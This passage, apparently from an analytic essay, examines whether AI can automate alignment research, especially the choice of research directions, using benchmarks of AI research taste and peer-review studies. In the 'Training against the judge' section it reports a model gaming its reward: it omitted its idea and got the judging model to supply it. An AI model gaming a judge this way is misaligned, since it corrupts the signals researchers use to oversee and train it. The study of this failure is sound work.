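| Open-ended work within one field | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Continued progress, possibly slower in mathematics and theory |
| Formalisation | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps a twofold gain from using AI as a sparring partner, with no step change within 18 months |
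| Strategic judgement | Deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa's evidence gets thinner towards the bottom of the table. For execution, he has benchmarks and reports from AI companies. For formalisation, he notes that researchers on three of the five agendas he considers say they haven't found the right precise questions, and he asks readers to tell him if a good benchmark exists. For strategic judgement, he calls his evidence "mostly negative", meaning that people who predict the automation of empirical work haven't claimed the same for strategic judgement. One person he heard from thought humans might have no better ideas about direction than AIs by the end of 2026, which he calls highly speculative. His own 18-month forecast, which runs to September 2027, is an informed guess.

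He acknowledges two ways he could be wrong. New tools for checking claims about alignment could turn some strategic questions into ordinary empirical ones. Taste could also turn out to be a product of general reasoning and search, in which case a machine could use search to find ideas that seem to require an intuitive leap.

Africa also claims that good direction-setting becomes more valuable as execution gets easier. This isn't obvious, because Anthropic suggests that agents might "brute force" their way past the need for taste. But running many experiments makes up for poor taste only if the team can tell afterwards which were worth running.

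According to Africa, the optimists he heard from thought the strategic work was unnecessary, and didn't claim that AI could do it. In their view, if a safety case can rest on several independent lines of evidence, researchers only need to gather a lot of evidence and weigh it. But Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the lines of evidence would be independent, and somebody would still have to notice which one was missing.

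### The client who doesn't know what to ask

An older form of the worry concerns the people who commission the research. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, described it in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't make her see why this is impossible. Wentworth thinks that people who hand alignment research to an AI likewise won't know what they need, which questions to ask, or even which requests make sense.

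In one of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague examines the model's internals and finds that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, only predicting what text would usually follow the question. Their boss concludes that they can trust the answer. The colleague's finding is correct, but deception was the wrong thing to test for, because the model's answer had nothing to do with whether the plan would work. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

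He also argues that trial and error won't fix the problem, because a client who can't see that something went wrong won't know to correct it. He advises people to learn more about alignment themselves, and expects even partial understanding to help. He has said that in his own work, coding an experiment takes hours to days, while working out which experiment would be useful takes weeks to months.

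Jonathan Paulson was one of several people who objected in the comments on Wentworth's post. He wrote that the argument proves too much, because people successfully delegate intellectual work all the time, and they can do so because it is often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it. Wentworth answered that in most such cases the client could have done the work, is buying a standardised product, or only wants to keep up appearances. Paulson replied that Tim Cook couldn't do all the work of designing an iPhone. Wentworth thought that Steve Jobs could have done any single piece of it.

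Another commenter pointed out that someone who knows nothing about rockets can still see whether astronauts have landed on the moon and come back. This is a strong reply when the goal is that clear. President Kennedy could have paid for a moon landing on delivery, but he couldn't have judged from the landing whether going to the moon was the best use of the money.

Steven Byrnes raised a different problem, that if people can't recognise a good idea in alignment when they see one, then alignment research by humans is in trouble too. He concluded that this inability can't be a reason to prefer human research. Wentworth answered that, in his experience, the people who want to hand the problem to AI are usually trying to avoid the hard parts, so they haven't thought about it very deeply. Holden Karnofsky said that this didn't describe him. He wanted people to do alignment research now, partly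 so that they would be better placed to automate it later. He argued that if today's researchers would succeed given much more time, they would also be reasonably likely to succeed with many roughly human-level AIs.

In a later review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy thought Wentworth hadn't engaged with his opponents' main hope that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. If that were mostly false, she wrote, even someone who solved alignment would fail to convince most of the people who mattered. She still thought outsourcing would need a very cautious approach, with safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build.

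Kosoy's point is convincing for ideas that somebody has already proposed. A commenter called aysja read Wentworth differently, as saying that people might well recognise a good solution but that this way of working won't produce one. On that reading, it helps much less that ideas are easy to check, because a client can judge every answer correctly and still never ask the question that matters.

### What an AI leaves out

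A commenter on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raised a similar objection. The commenter had looked up how long small neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. The commenter thought the shorter figure actually measured how long they take to diffuse out of the gap between two nerve cells, and that the people who quoted it had wrongly assumed reabsorption cleared the gap. Repeating the experiments would give the same two numbers, so to find the mistake, someone has to ask whether one experiment is measuring the wrong thing.

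Carlsmith agreed that ordinary science needs a lot of this kind of thinking, but that doesn't make the research conceptual in his sense. If an AI suggested that the shorter figure was measuring something else, scientists could plausibly test the suggestion.

The commenter's next objection was harder to answer. Suppose someone asks an AI whether a paper is missing any key idea. People can usually check an idea the AI names, but if it says the paper looks good, nobody can confirm that nothing is missing. A developer could reward an AI for producing verifiable ideas and still not know whether it was constantly missing important things.

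Another reply in the thread suggested aiming lower, for an AI that at least raises the considerations it already knows about, or that is not much worse than human researchers at raising important ones. The second standard is useful because it doesn't require a complete list of everything worth considering. People could compare what the AI raised with what good researchers raised, though they would miss anything both overlooked.

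Carlsmith replied that, so long as the AI isn't scheming, other fields have much the same problem. An AI company also wants its systems to suggest new ideas, such as a better architecture for language models, and it can check the ideas they suggest without knowing which ones they left out. He was looking for reasons why alignment would be harder than capabilities research, and general pessimism about training didn't seem to him to be one. A training method that fails to produce good conceptual thinking will hold back the rest of science too, and companies will have a strong commercial reason to fix it.

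The commenter roughly agreed with that, but noted that nobody yet knew which methods would work. It is a good answer to the claim that alignment is a special case. It is less reassuring about the choice of direction, because a problem common to every field can still do more damage in one of them. If alignment researchers overlook a way for a model to be dangerous, they might not find out until the model causes harm.

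A commenter raised the related point that Carlsmith's alignment MVP would also have to make sure the pieces of the research add up to a workable plan. Carlsmith was happy to assume that the system would need to make and pursue long-term plans, and didn't think this changed his analysis much. He added that an AI wouldn't need any long-term aims to assess somebody else's plan, and could do it in five minutes in exchange for a piece of candy. That removes one worry about the AI's motives, but people would still need a way to tell whether its assessment was any good.

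### A hundred projects

An invented example shows how accurate checking can still fail to prevent the larger loss. A company can afford 100 projects. In direction A, 80% of projects give valid results, each worth 1 unit. In direction B, only 10% do, and the company doesn't know whether each valid result is worth 20 units or 4.

| | Direction A | Direction B, if results are worth 20 | Direction B, if results are worth 4 |
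|---|---|---|---|
| Valid results from 100 projects | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Value of each | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| Total value | 80 | 200 | 40 |

If the company chooses A and 5% of the 80 results it accepts are false, it loses 4 units, which perfect checking would recover. But if B's results are worth 20 units each, the company gives up 120 units by choosing A instead of B. If they are worth 4 units each, A is better by 40 units.

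The company can't tell from its finished results which of these is true, because it has the same 80 papers from A either way. If it rewards its agents for results that pass checks, they get 80 rewards for A and 10 for B in both cases. Agents trained on those rewards would learn to prefer A even when B was worth far more.

More generally, let *p* be the share of projects that give valid results and *v* the value of each result. B is the better choice when

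$$\frac{v_B}{v_A} > \frac{p_A}{p_B} = \frac{0.8}{0.1} = 8$$

Checking results gives the company good estimates of the right-hand side. It doesn't tell the company anything about the left.

The example makes a strong assumption, that these values exist and that somebody could know them. If nobody can tell whether a result in B is worth 20 or 4, nobody can call A a mistake. But the company doesn't need an exact figure. If *q* is the probability that B's results are worth 20, B's expected total is 40 + 160*q*, which is higher than A's 80 whenever *q* is above 25%. A rough judgement may be enough to tell whether *q* is above that threshold.

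The example also treats a false result as merely worthless, but in safety research a false result can do harm, for instance by leading a company to release a dangerous system. If each of the four false results did 29 units of harm on top of its lost value, the total loss from the errors would be 120 units, the same as the loss from the wrong choice of direction. So the example doesn't show that direction matters more than checking. If Bowkis and colleagues are right about how bad a wrong safety assessment could be, the harm could be far greater.

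The example also doesn't show that real research looks like this. If directions whose results are easy to check are usually also the valuable ones, rewarding passed checks will do little damage. Wen and colleagues might also answer that agents can work on A while people work on B. That helps if B mainly needs human attention, but less if B needs the same computing budget.

Trying B on a small scale would make a considerable difference. Suppose the company puts 10 of its 100 projects into B. There is about a 65% chance that at least one of them gives a valid result. If the company can see what that result is worth, it puts the other 90 projects into whichever direction is better. If the pilot gives no valid result, the company goes back to A.

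When B's results are worth only 4, this plan yields 76 units on average, 4 fewer than choosing A from the start. When they are worth 20, it yields about 162 units, 82 more than choosing A. The pilot is therefore worth running if the company thinks there is at least a 5% chance that B is the more valuable direction.

This is a strong reply to the critics wherever pilots take few resources and the value of a result is visible soon after it arrives. But some directions may give nothing useful until a team has worked on them for years, and the value of a safety result may only become clear after a more powerful system is in use. The company can also waste the pilot by scoring it by passed checks. B will then probably get about one pass in ten, against eight in ten for A, and the company will drop B whether its results are worth 4 units or 20.

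## The case that judgement of research directions can be measured and trained

The company choosing between directions A and B couldn't tell what B's results would be worth. People usually know much more about choices researchers made ten years ago, including whether others built on the work and how well its methods did on later benchmarks. Some researchers think an AI can learn from this record to judge research directions, and that tests on past research can measure how good its judgement is.

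Human researchers get little feedback on their own ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that language models can acquire research intuition more efficiently than people, because they can read countless papers and learn from the results.

In a backtest, the tester hides the outcome of past research from the judge and then scores the judge's choice against that outcome. The tester needs a ground truth, meaning an outcome that counts as the right answer, but a good one is hard to find for the choice of a problem.

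### Turning citations into preferences

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and measures a paper's impact by its expected citations over all future years. It draws on Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and argues that scientific researchers express that verdict partly through what they cite.

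Raw citation counts would be misleading, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. So the team took 2.1 million preprints published up to the end of 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and roughly the same date. They kept a pair only if the citation counts of the more cited paper, $c_{\text{hi}}$, and the less cited one, $c_{\text{lo}}$, were far enough apart:

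$$c_{\text{hi}} - c_{\text{lo}} \ge 8 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{c_{\text{hi}} - c_{\text{lo}}}{c_{\text{hi}}} \ge 0.3$$

A pair with 20 and 12 citations passes both tests, but a pair with 100 and 80 fails the second. The tests left 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them from physics and about 10% from computer science.

The team then trained language models to predict the more cited paper in each pair. The resulting model, Scientific Judge, reads the two titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning and picks one. During training it answers each question eight times. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

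$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If six of the eight answers are right, each right answer scores about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the right answers, without anyone telling it which features of a paper matter.

### How well the judge predicts citations

In the tests, the judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed, and has to be right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. The best judge, built on an open model with 30 billion parameters, got 82.7% of 1,000 pairs right, up from 69.7% before training. Some smaller models improved far more, but part of their gain probably came from learning to ignore the order. The smallest scored only 5.3% before training, well below random guessing.

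GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training. In computer science it scored 87.5%, compared with 83.5% for the trained judge. General-purpose models evidently have much of whatever ability this test measures, although their training data may also have included information about how some of the papers fared.

A test on papers from 2025, after the training data ends, makes it less likely that the trained judge relied on memory. Training raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers, and from 69.6% to 81.4% on the 194 pairs published in the last four months of the year, after the release of the underlying model. This is good evidence that the judge learned something it can apply to new papers. But the citation counts date from July 2026, so they cover at most a year and a half after each paper's publication.

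Training also improved judgement in fields outside the training data, though by less. A version trained only on computer science improved by 9.3 points in that field and by 6.5 points in physics, where it reached 70.9%. The judge trained on all available fields, which did not include biology, improved from 65.0% to 70.6% in biology, though that test had only 160 pairs.

A judge could also do well by spotting work from famous groups or on fashionable topics. Tong and colleagues checked for this with 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subfield and quarter, and another 245 pairs in which the papers were on very similar topics. Training still improved both main models' accuracy on these sets, by 8.3 to 11.8 points. So fame and fashion are unlikely to explain the whole gain, though the team accepts that its controls can't remove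 every bias from citations.

The design has two weaknesses that matter more for choosing a direction. The main test leaves out close calls, because it uses only pairs of papers that are at least 32 citations apart and in which the less cited paper has at most half as many citations as the other. The judge also reads the abstracts of finished papers, which often reveal the results.

A much smaller test suggests that the second weakness could be serious. Models had to predict how 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models ranked by how quickly they gathered citations, using descriptions with the results removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 were about equally bad at this. Gemini did considerably better when given the full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss results. This is weak evidence because the papers were few, came from one narrow area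 and all had at least 20 citations, but the larger study lacks this comparison.

### Training a model to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues next used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model. This model, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. There is no correct answer, so the model writes eight proposals and the judge compares all 28 pairs. The reward for each proposal is the share of the other seven that it beats, so one that beats six gets 0.86.

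In the evaluation, three other language models judged which of two proposals would get more citations, and the majority vote decided. The larger trained model's proposals beat those of its untrained version for 81.5% of 200 source papers and for 83.0% of another 200 published later.

These figures look less impressive beside another run, whose reward came from a judge that had never been trained on citations. Its proposals still won 73.0% and 70.5% of the time. So most of the improvement came from using a language model's judgements as the reward, and the citation data added 8.5 and 12.5 points. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has carried out any of the ideas.

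*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of language models' judgements of ideas. Jiang generated 200 research ideas, half from a system that searched literature from before June 2023 and half from the same model without search. An idea scored points if it closely resembled a paper from the following 30 months, with more points if that paper was highly cited or appeared at a top conference. Ideas with no match scored zero. Ideas from the system with search averaged 0.297, and those from the model without search averaged 0.119. A language model that rated the same ideas out of 10 gave the two groups nearly equal averages, 7.44 and 7.40. Among the ideas from the system with search, those the rater considered more novel were somewhat less likely to match influential later work (correlation −0.29).

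The language model gave 8 out of 10 to one idea, a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents, but the idea matched no paper. Jiang thinks it was too broad to become a publishable contribution. He concludes that training idea generators against such ratings could make their proposals sound more impressive but have less substance.

However, the model's knowledge runs to December 2023, six months past the cutoff in his test, so it may have been trained on some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate. Both systems used the same model, so this probably affects their scores more than the comparison between them. The three models that voted on Scientific Thinker's proposals were right by majority vote on 84.4% of pairs of real papers, a better record than that of Jiang's judge. But those papers were finished, and a model that can pick out a successful paper may not be able to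 pick out an idea that will succeed.

### Tests that ask for a direction

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to the decision a research manager has to make. It has 500 tasks in four areas of AI, each with a library of papers published up to a cutoff date. In 125 of the tasks, the system picks from a fixed list the direction most likely to gain momentum. In another 125, it ranks research options for a hypothetical team planning its next few months. The correct answers come from papers published after the cutoff date.

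Research agents, which search the library and work through the problem in stages, made their reasoning easier to trace than simpler systems did. But their forecasts matched later developments only modestly better than those of language models without such tools, and not on every kind of task. Tian and colleagues found that agents often cited relevant evidence but still made wrong forecasts. A person who read only the citations could easily trust such an answer too much. Adding a check between the evidence and the final decision helped.

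Even a perfect score on this test would show only that a system can predict where a field is going. If a field takes up a fashionable topic that leads nowhere, that topic is still the correct answer.

*IdeaTaste* froze the literature of four areas of AI at the end of 2025, had agents write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers from 2026. The agents ran on six language models and wrote in groups, usually of 300. Some groups got only a description of the area, while others got a topic for each agent, a map of the field, or topics plus access to each other's earlier proposals.

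The benchmark compares the literature that proposals cite and the ideas they describe. Since even human researchers rarely have quite the same idea, it scores agents relative to how well the 2026 papers match one another. Agents reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. Making the groups up to 17 times larger helped only a little.

### Finding the problem and finding the approach

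The benchmark paper's most important conclusion for the dispute about direction is that agents seldom arrive at a community's concrete approaches, though they readily reach the directions it works on. In one case, a human paper and two agent proposals all tackled the delay when a model has to fetch parts of itself from slower memory. The human researchers retrained the model to reuse parts it had fetched recently. One proposal took the same approach, while the other left the model unchanged and tried to predict which parts it would need.

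If, as this evidence suggests, agents generally do better at finding directions than at working out how to pursue them, an automated researcher's weak point would be its choice of method, which people can often test within weeks. The critics would then be worried about the wrong choice. Africa, for instance, expects judgement about directions to be among the last things that AI automates.

The evidence is less clear than that conclusion suggests. The broad test of directions covered one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in one area, research on automated research itself. It labelled each paper and proposal by task and method. The 2026 papers had 200 different task labels. Proposals from agents that received topics and could read each other's work had 192, but proposals from agents that chose freely had only 36. So the agents covered the field's tasks much better when the experiment had already spread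 them across its topics than when they chose for themselves.

A finer comparison splits each idea into parts. These figures show the share of 2026 papers that had a match on each part, for the same area and with agents choosing freely.

| Part of the idea | Matched by another 2026 paper | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 7.0% | 2.1% |
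| Motivation | 38.3% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Approach | 4.5% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Humans' approaches also match less often than their problems, because an approach is more specific. Relative to humans, DeepSeek did worse on approaches than on problems, but even on problems it reached only about a ninth of the human level. Llama came closer to the human level on approaches than on problems here, and across all four areas it reached roughly a third of that level on every part. The finding is evidence against the view that direction is the main bottleneck, but mostly for agents that start with a topic.

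It is also unclear how far matching the field is a sign of good taste. Llama matched more human ideas than any other model, yet expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest.

### Choosing which experiment to run

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tests a narrower kind of judgement against real experimental results. An automated researcher worked on 20 machine learning tasks, each with a fixed dataset and measure of success, for 24 hours per task on one GPU. At each step it wrote 15 candidate solutions, and a preference model chose which one to run. The model compared the candidates in a knockout tournament, using their code and the scores of earlier attempts.

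In the main experiment, the preference model was the same language model that generated the candidates, with unchanged weights and a carefully tuned prompt. The team didn't train it on anyone's preferences, despite its name. They had it choose which candidate looked better rather than predict scores, because language models had been unreliable at predicting scores in early trials.

On a scale where 1 is the best published result, choosing candidates at random gave an average score of 0.684. Choosing with the preference model raised the average to 0.711. A second version, which ran small pilot experiments before choosing, reached 0.729, although the pilots used up part of its 24 hours. Running all 15 candidates at every step and keeping the best one would have given 0.748 if the extra computing time hadn't counted. The version with pilots closed about 70% of the gap between random choice and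 0.748.

This is the best evidence that a model's choices can save research effort. It also supports running pilots, at least where early results help predict later ones. But all the candidates were solutions to a task that someone else had set.

Records of real experiments can improve this kind of judgement further. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 records from nine research settings. Knowledge from earlier experiments helped language models rank untried changes in the same setting, raising the rank correlation with the true order by 0.27. When an automated researcher used these predictions to decide what to run, its best improvement was 15.8% larger than without that knowledge. With knowledge from other settings, it was 11.6% larger.

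### Attention and merit

One objection to learning taste from citations is that they measure attention rather than scientific merit. *PreScience* (2026), a benchmark for scientific forecasting that includes citation prediction, calls them a limited signal of scientific impact. For example, a judge trained on physics citations from the 1870s would probably have learned to favour work on the aether, which physicists later abandoned.

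Tong and colleagues can reply that their judge also predicts other verdicts. Without further training, the 30-billion-parameter version picked the paper with the better peer-review score in 88.5% of pairs from a large machine learning conference. It did almost as well on a measure of online attention. But the online result only shows that the judge can predict attention, and most of the conference pairs should have been easy, because the median gap was 6.1 points on a 10-point scale. Reviewers can also favour ideas that turn out to be wrong, such as the aether in the nineteenth century.

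Other researchers avoid the problem by asking which idea worked. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and counts the idea with the better benchmark score as the winner. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* uses similar pairs and adds a test on 35 unpublished ideas that human researchers had implemented, so the model couldn't have read the results. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), earlier studies found that language models pick the better of two options more often than chance.

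These benchmark outcomes are much better evidence of merit than citations, but somebody has to choose the benchmark before comparing two ideas on it. The backtests with the most objective answers therefore don't test the choice of problem, and those that do have to rely on what the field later cited or pursued.

### Directions that nobody took

A neglected direction has no citations to count and no later papers to match. Foster and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem when they tested their preference model on old runs. They counted as correct whichever of two solutions had eventually led to the higher score. But the old runs had spent more time improving solutions with good early scores, so solutions that started with low scores had fewer chances to improve. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that this biases their test's correct answers.

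*IdeaTaste* tested whether the proposals that matched no human paper were good ideas that the field had missed. Eleven reviewers read 96 proposals and 96 human papers without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average rating for expected success was 46.6 for the unmatched proposals, 54.2 for the matched ones and 70.7 for the human papers. The paper concludes that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker directions, and that the field hadn't overlooked much.

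That helps answer the objection that a low score just means the AI is ahead of its time. It is weaker evidence about neglected directions in general. The two groups, with only 48 proposals each, got nearly the same overall rating (37.9 and 39.2). Reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, so they usually had a good idea of the source. Most importantly, nobody ran the projects. The reviewers were predicting success, and reviewers from a field that neglects a direction may well underrate it.

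Tong and colleagues mention that some papers receive few citations at first but become influential years later, and they suggest modelling how citations change over time. A judge trained on those papers might learn what fields tend to overlook. It would still learn nothing from directions that stayed neglected, including any that deserved attention.

### Training against the judge

A judge that is right about ordinary proposals may fail once another model is trained to satisfy it. *Debate as Reward* (2026) reports this failure in training a model to generate scientific ideas. A language model judged whether each output matched the idea in a real paper, and the generator found many ways to get the reward without producing a matching idea. In one case, it left the idea out and got the judge to supply it in the judge's own reasoning. The researchers tried more than fifty prompts for the judge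 and eventually had several agents deliberate over each verdict.

Three models that had played no part in Scientific Thinker's training also judged its proposals favourably. The proposals therefore probably didn't just exploit quirks of one judge, but this check would miss a weakness shared by all four models. The Meta experiment is more reassuring, because real test scores improved when the agent kept the candidate that the preference model ranked highest out of 15. But picking from 15 candidates gives much less opportunity to exploit a judge's flaws than thousands of rounds of training do. Tong and colleagues suggest carrying out some of Scientific Thinker's ideas in future work. That would be slow, but it would show whether training had improved the proposals or only raised their ratings.

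### The training-proxy argument

Bowkis and colleagues have a more general objection that would apply even if the judge were accurate and nobody could game it. They distinguish the true task, which people want an AI to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests. An AI that gets good at the proxy may have learned a lot about what drives a model's behaviour. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, it may have learned only to predict their results.

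To find out, people would have to either score the AI on the true task or have a theory of generalisation good enough to predict how training on the other task affects performance on the true one. Bowkis and colleagues think neither option is available yet for the hard-to-supervise parts of alignment research.

The same reasoning applies to research taste. The proxy task is to predict which of two papers got more citations, and the true task might be to decide which safety problem to work on before building a more capable system. Tong and colleagues showed that their judge transfers across years, fields and measures of success, though the gains were smaller in physics and biology than in computer science. They could check each transfer because they already had the answers. Their results are evidence about how this kind of judgement generalises, but choosing safety research for a system that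 doesn't exist yet is probably a bigger step than any of these transfers, and nobody has the answers needed to check it.

Backtests could still help to build the missing theory. Bowkis and colleagues suggest something close to this, using completed research that is too recent for a model to have read about, because it contains hard judgements whose answers are now known. Researchers could train models on different proxies and see which training helps most on those problems. Weaker models with earlier knowledge cutoffs would be useful here, since more research has been completed after their cutoffs. For direction judgement, the completed research would have to include cases in which people followed more than one direction, each for long enough to compare them.

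## How well people judge research before it is done

A backtest of research taste usually takes its answers from what people cited, rated highly or chose to pursue, so it depends on their judgement. The other two positions also depend on how well people judge research. Leike trusts people to recognise promising ideas, while Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can reliably steer a body of research.

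Science funders have long studied this question because they must choose between projects before anyone has done the work. Most of the data come from medicine.

### Review scores and later output

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives each grant application a percentile score based on an expert panel's ratings. Lower scores are better, and the NIH funds applications roughly in order of score until the money runs out. Reviewers consider the project's significance, approach and innovation, the investigator's skill and the research environment. Of these criteria, significance is the closest to a judgement of research direction.

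In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores for 137,215 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008 with what the grants produced. Grants that scored ten points worse produced research with about 19% fewer citations. Part of this difference reflected reputation, since established applicants tend to get both good scores and many citations. But when Li and Agha adjusted for the applicants' publications, earlier grants and institutions, the difference was still about 15%. The economist Lars Lefgren called this good news because it suggested that reviewers "do on average have a clue", as quoted in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*.

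Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of these grants had scores too poor to win funding today. The NIH now seldom funds anything beyond the 20th percentile, so the useful question is whether reviewers can rank the applications within that range. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better and found that the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 334 produced no citations.

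The two results are compatible. In the reanalysis, each extra point on the score went with 9.6 fewer citations, so two groups of grants ten points apart would differ by almost 100 citations per grant on average, a large difference when the median grant had about 128. But citation counts vary so widely among grants with the same score that the score predicts very little about any one grant. An agency that funds thousands of projects can benefit from a small average advantage, but such a weak signal is much less useful to a team making a single choice of agenda for the next three years.

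### The projects nobody funded

Both analyses cover only grants that the NIH funded, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have produced. This is selective observation, where the score being tested also determines which projects' outcomes can be seen, and it can make good reviewers look as if they can't predict which projects will do well.

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals and funds the 200 with the best scores. Half of these succeed, 52 of the 100 with higher scores and 48 of the other 100. Among the funded proposals, the scores seem to predict almost nothing. This result is consistent with two very different possibilities for the 800 proposals that the funder rejected.

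| Group | Proposals | Successes if reviewers can spot bad proposals | Successes if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded, better scores | 100 | 52 | 52 |
| Funded, worse scores | 100 | 48 | 48 |
| Rejected, so nobody sees the outcome | 800 | 120 | 400 |

The 200 proposals the reviewers chose gave about 100 successes. A random choice of 200 would have given about 44 if the reviewers are skilled and about 100 if they aren't, but the funder's records are the same in both cases.

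Statisticians call the shrinking correlation range restriction. If *r* is the correlation between score and outcome across all proposals, and *u* is the standard deviation of the funded proposals' scores divided by that of all the scores, then under standard assumptions the correlation among the funded proposals is

$$r_{\text{funded}} = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With normally distributed scores and funding for the top 20%, *u* is about 0.47, so a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.26. By the same calculation, the 1% of variation that Fang and colleagues found implies a correlation of roughly 0.2 across all applications. This estimate is crude because citations are far from normally distributed. But it suggests that the scores would not be a strong predictor even if we could observe the results of every application, unless reviewers are much better at spotting bad proposals than at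 ranking good ones. That may well be the case, as Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones.

Li and Agha's data show how selection can distort the relationship between review scores and citations. About 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than 50, and among these, grants with worse scores tended to have more citations. NIH staff had made exceptions to fund these applications, and Li and Agha think the staff picked good ones despite their poor scores.

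Often, most of the outcomes are missing. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* uses 2,063 applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, with a median of ten reviewers per application. Only 227 were funded, so the study has no outcomes for the other 1,836. An AI company that ran only the projects its reviewers liked would also have no outcomes for the rest. It could fill part of this gap by also running a few poorly rated projects, picked at random.

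### Papers that journals rejected

Journals offer a partial way around the problem, because a paper that one journal rejects often appears in another. A leading chemistry journal rejected 1,021 of the manuscripts it reviewed in 2000, and 94% of those later appeared in other journals, according to *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication*.

*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) tracked papers that three elite medical journals had accepted or rejected. The sample was 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004, according to *In This Issue* (2015), a summary in the journal that published the study. Judged by later citations, editors and reviewers generally made good decisions, but they also rejected many papers that went on to be highly cited. EASE's *Peer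 review effectiveness* (2016) summarises the argument that selection methods which raise the average quality of published science may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work.

This matters for the choice of direction because a few projects may account for most of the value. In the earlier example of a company with 100 projects, direction B's rare successes might account for most of it.

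The comparison has weaknesses. Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, quotes the study's methods section, which limits the rejected group to manuscripts that were eventually published, so papers that authors gave up on are missing. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* notes that a rejected paper comes out later, perhaps improved by the reviewers' comments, and that a prominent journal attracts citations to whatever it prints.

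That last effect doesn't easily explain the results at a smaller journal, the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that the journal's own articles averaged 34.4 citations, while papers it rejected but other journals published averaged 13.7. Yet 57% of the rejected manuscripts had gone to journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's articles get cited. So the editors and reviewers probably did recognise something about the papers. But they could read the results before judging, and someone choosing a direction can't.

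### Whether reviewers agree

Elizabeth Pier and her colleagues recreated the NIH's review process to test how well reviewers agree. They examined how 43 reviewers rated and criticised the same group of 25 applications. The NIH had funded all 25, some immediately and some after revision, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains. The reviewers showed no agreement about the applications' quality. They also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

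Discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers and rose to 0.67 within panels after discussion, but it was −0.05 between panels. If the staff of an AI company talk until they agree that a direction is promising, they too may only have persuaded one another, and a different group might not reach the same verdict.

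Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, gave a good reason not to read too much into results like Pier's. A common measure of agreement between reviewers is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between proposals}}{\text{variance between proposals} + \text{variance between reviewers}}$$

If the variance between proposals and the variance between reviewers' scores for the same proposal are both 1, reliability is 0.5. If the proposals are about equally good, and the variance between them is only 0.1, reliability falls to 0.09 even though the reviewers disagree no more than before. Using data from the full range of submissions to two funders, Erosheva and colleagues showed that analyzing only the top proposals can easily give a reliability estimate of zero, even when reliability across the whole range is higher.

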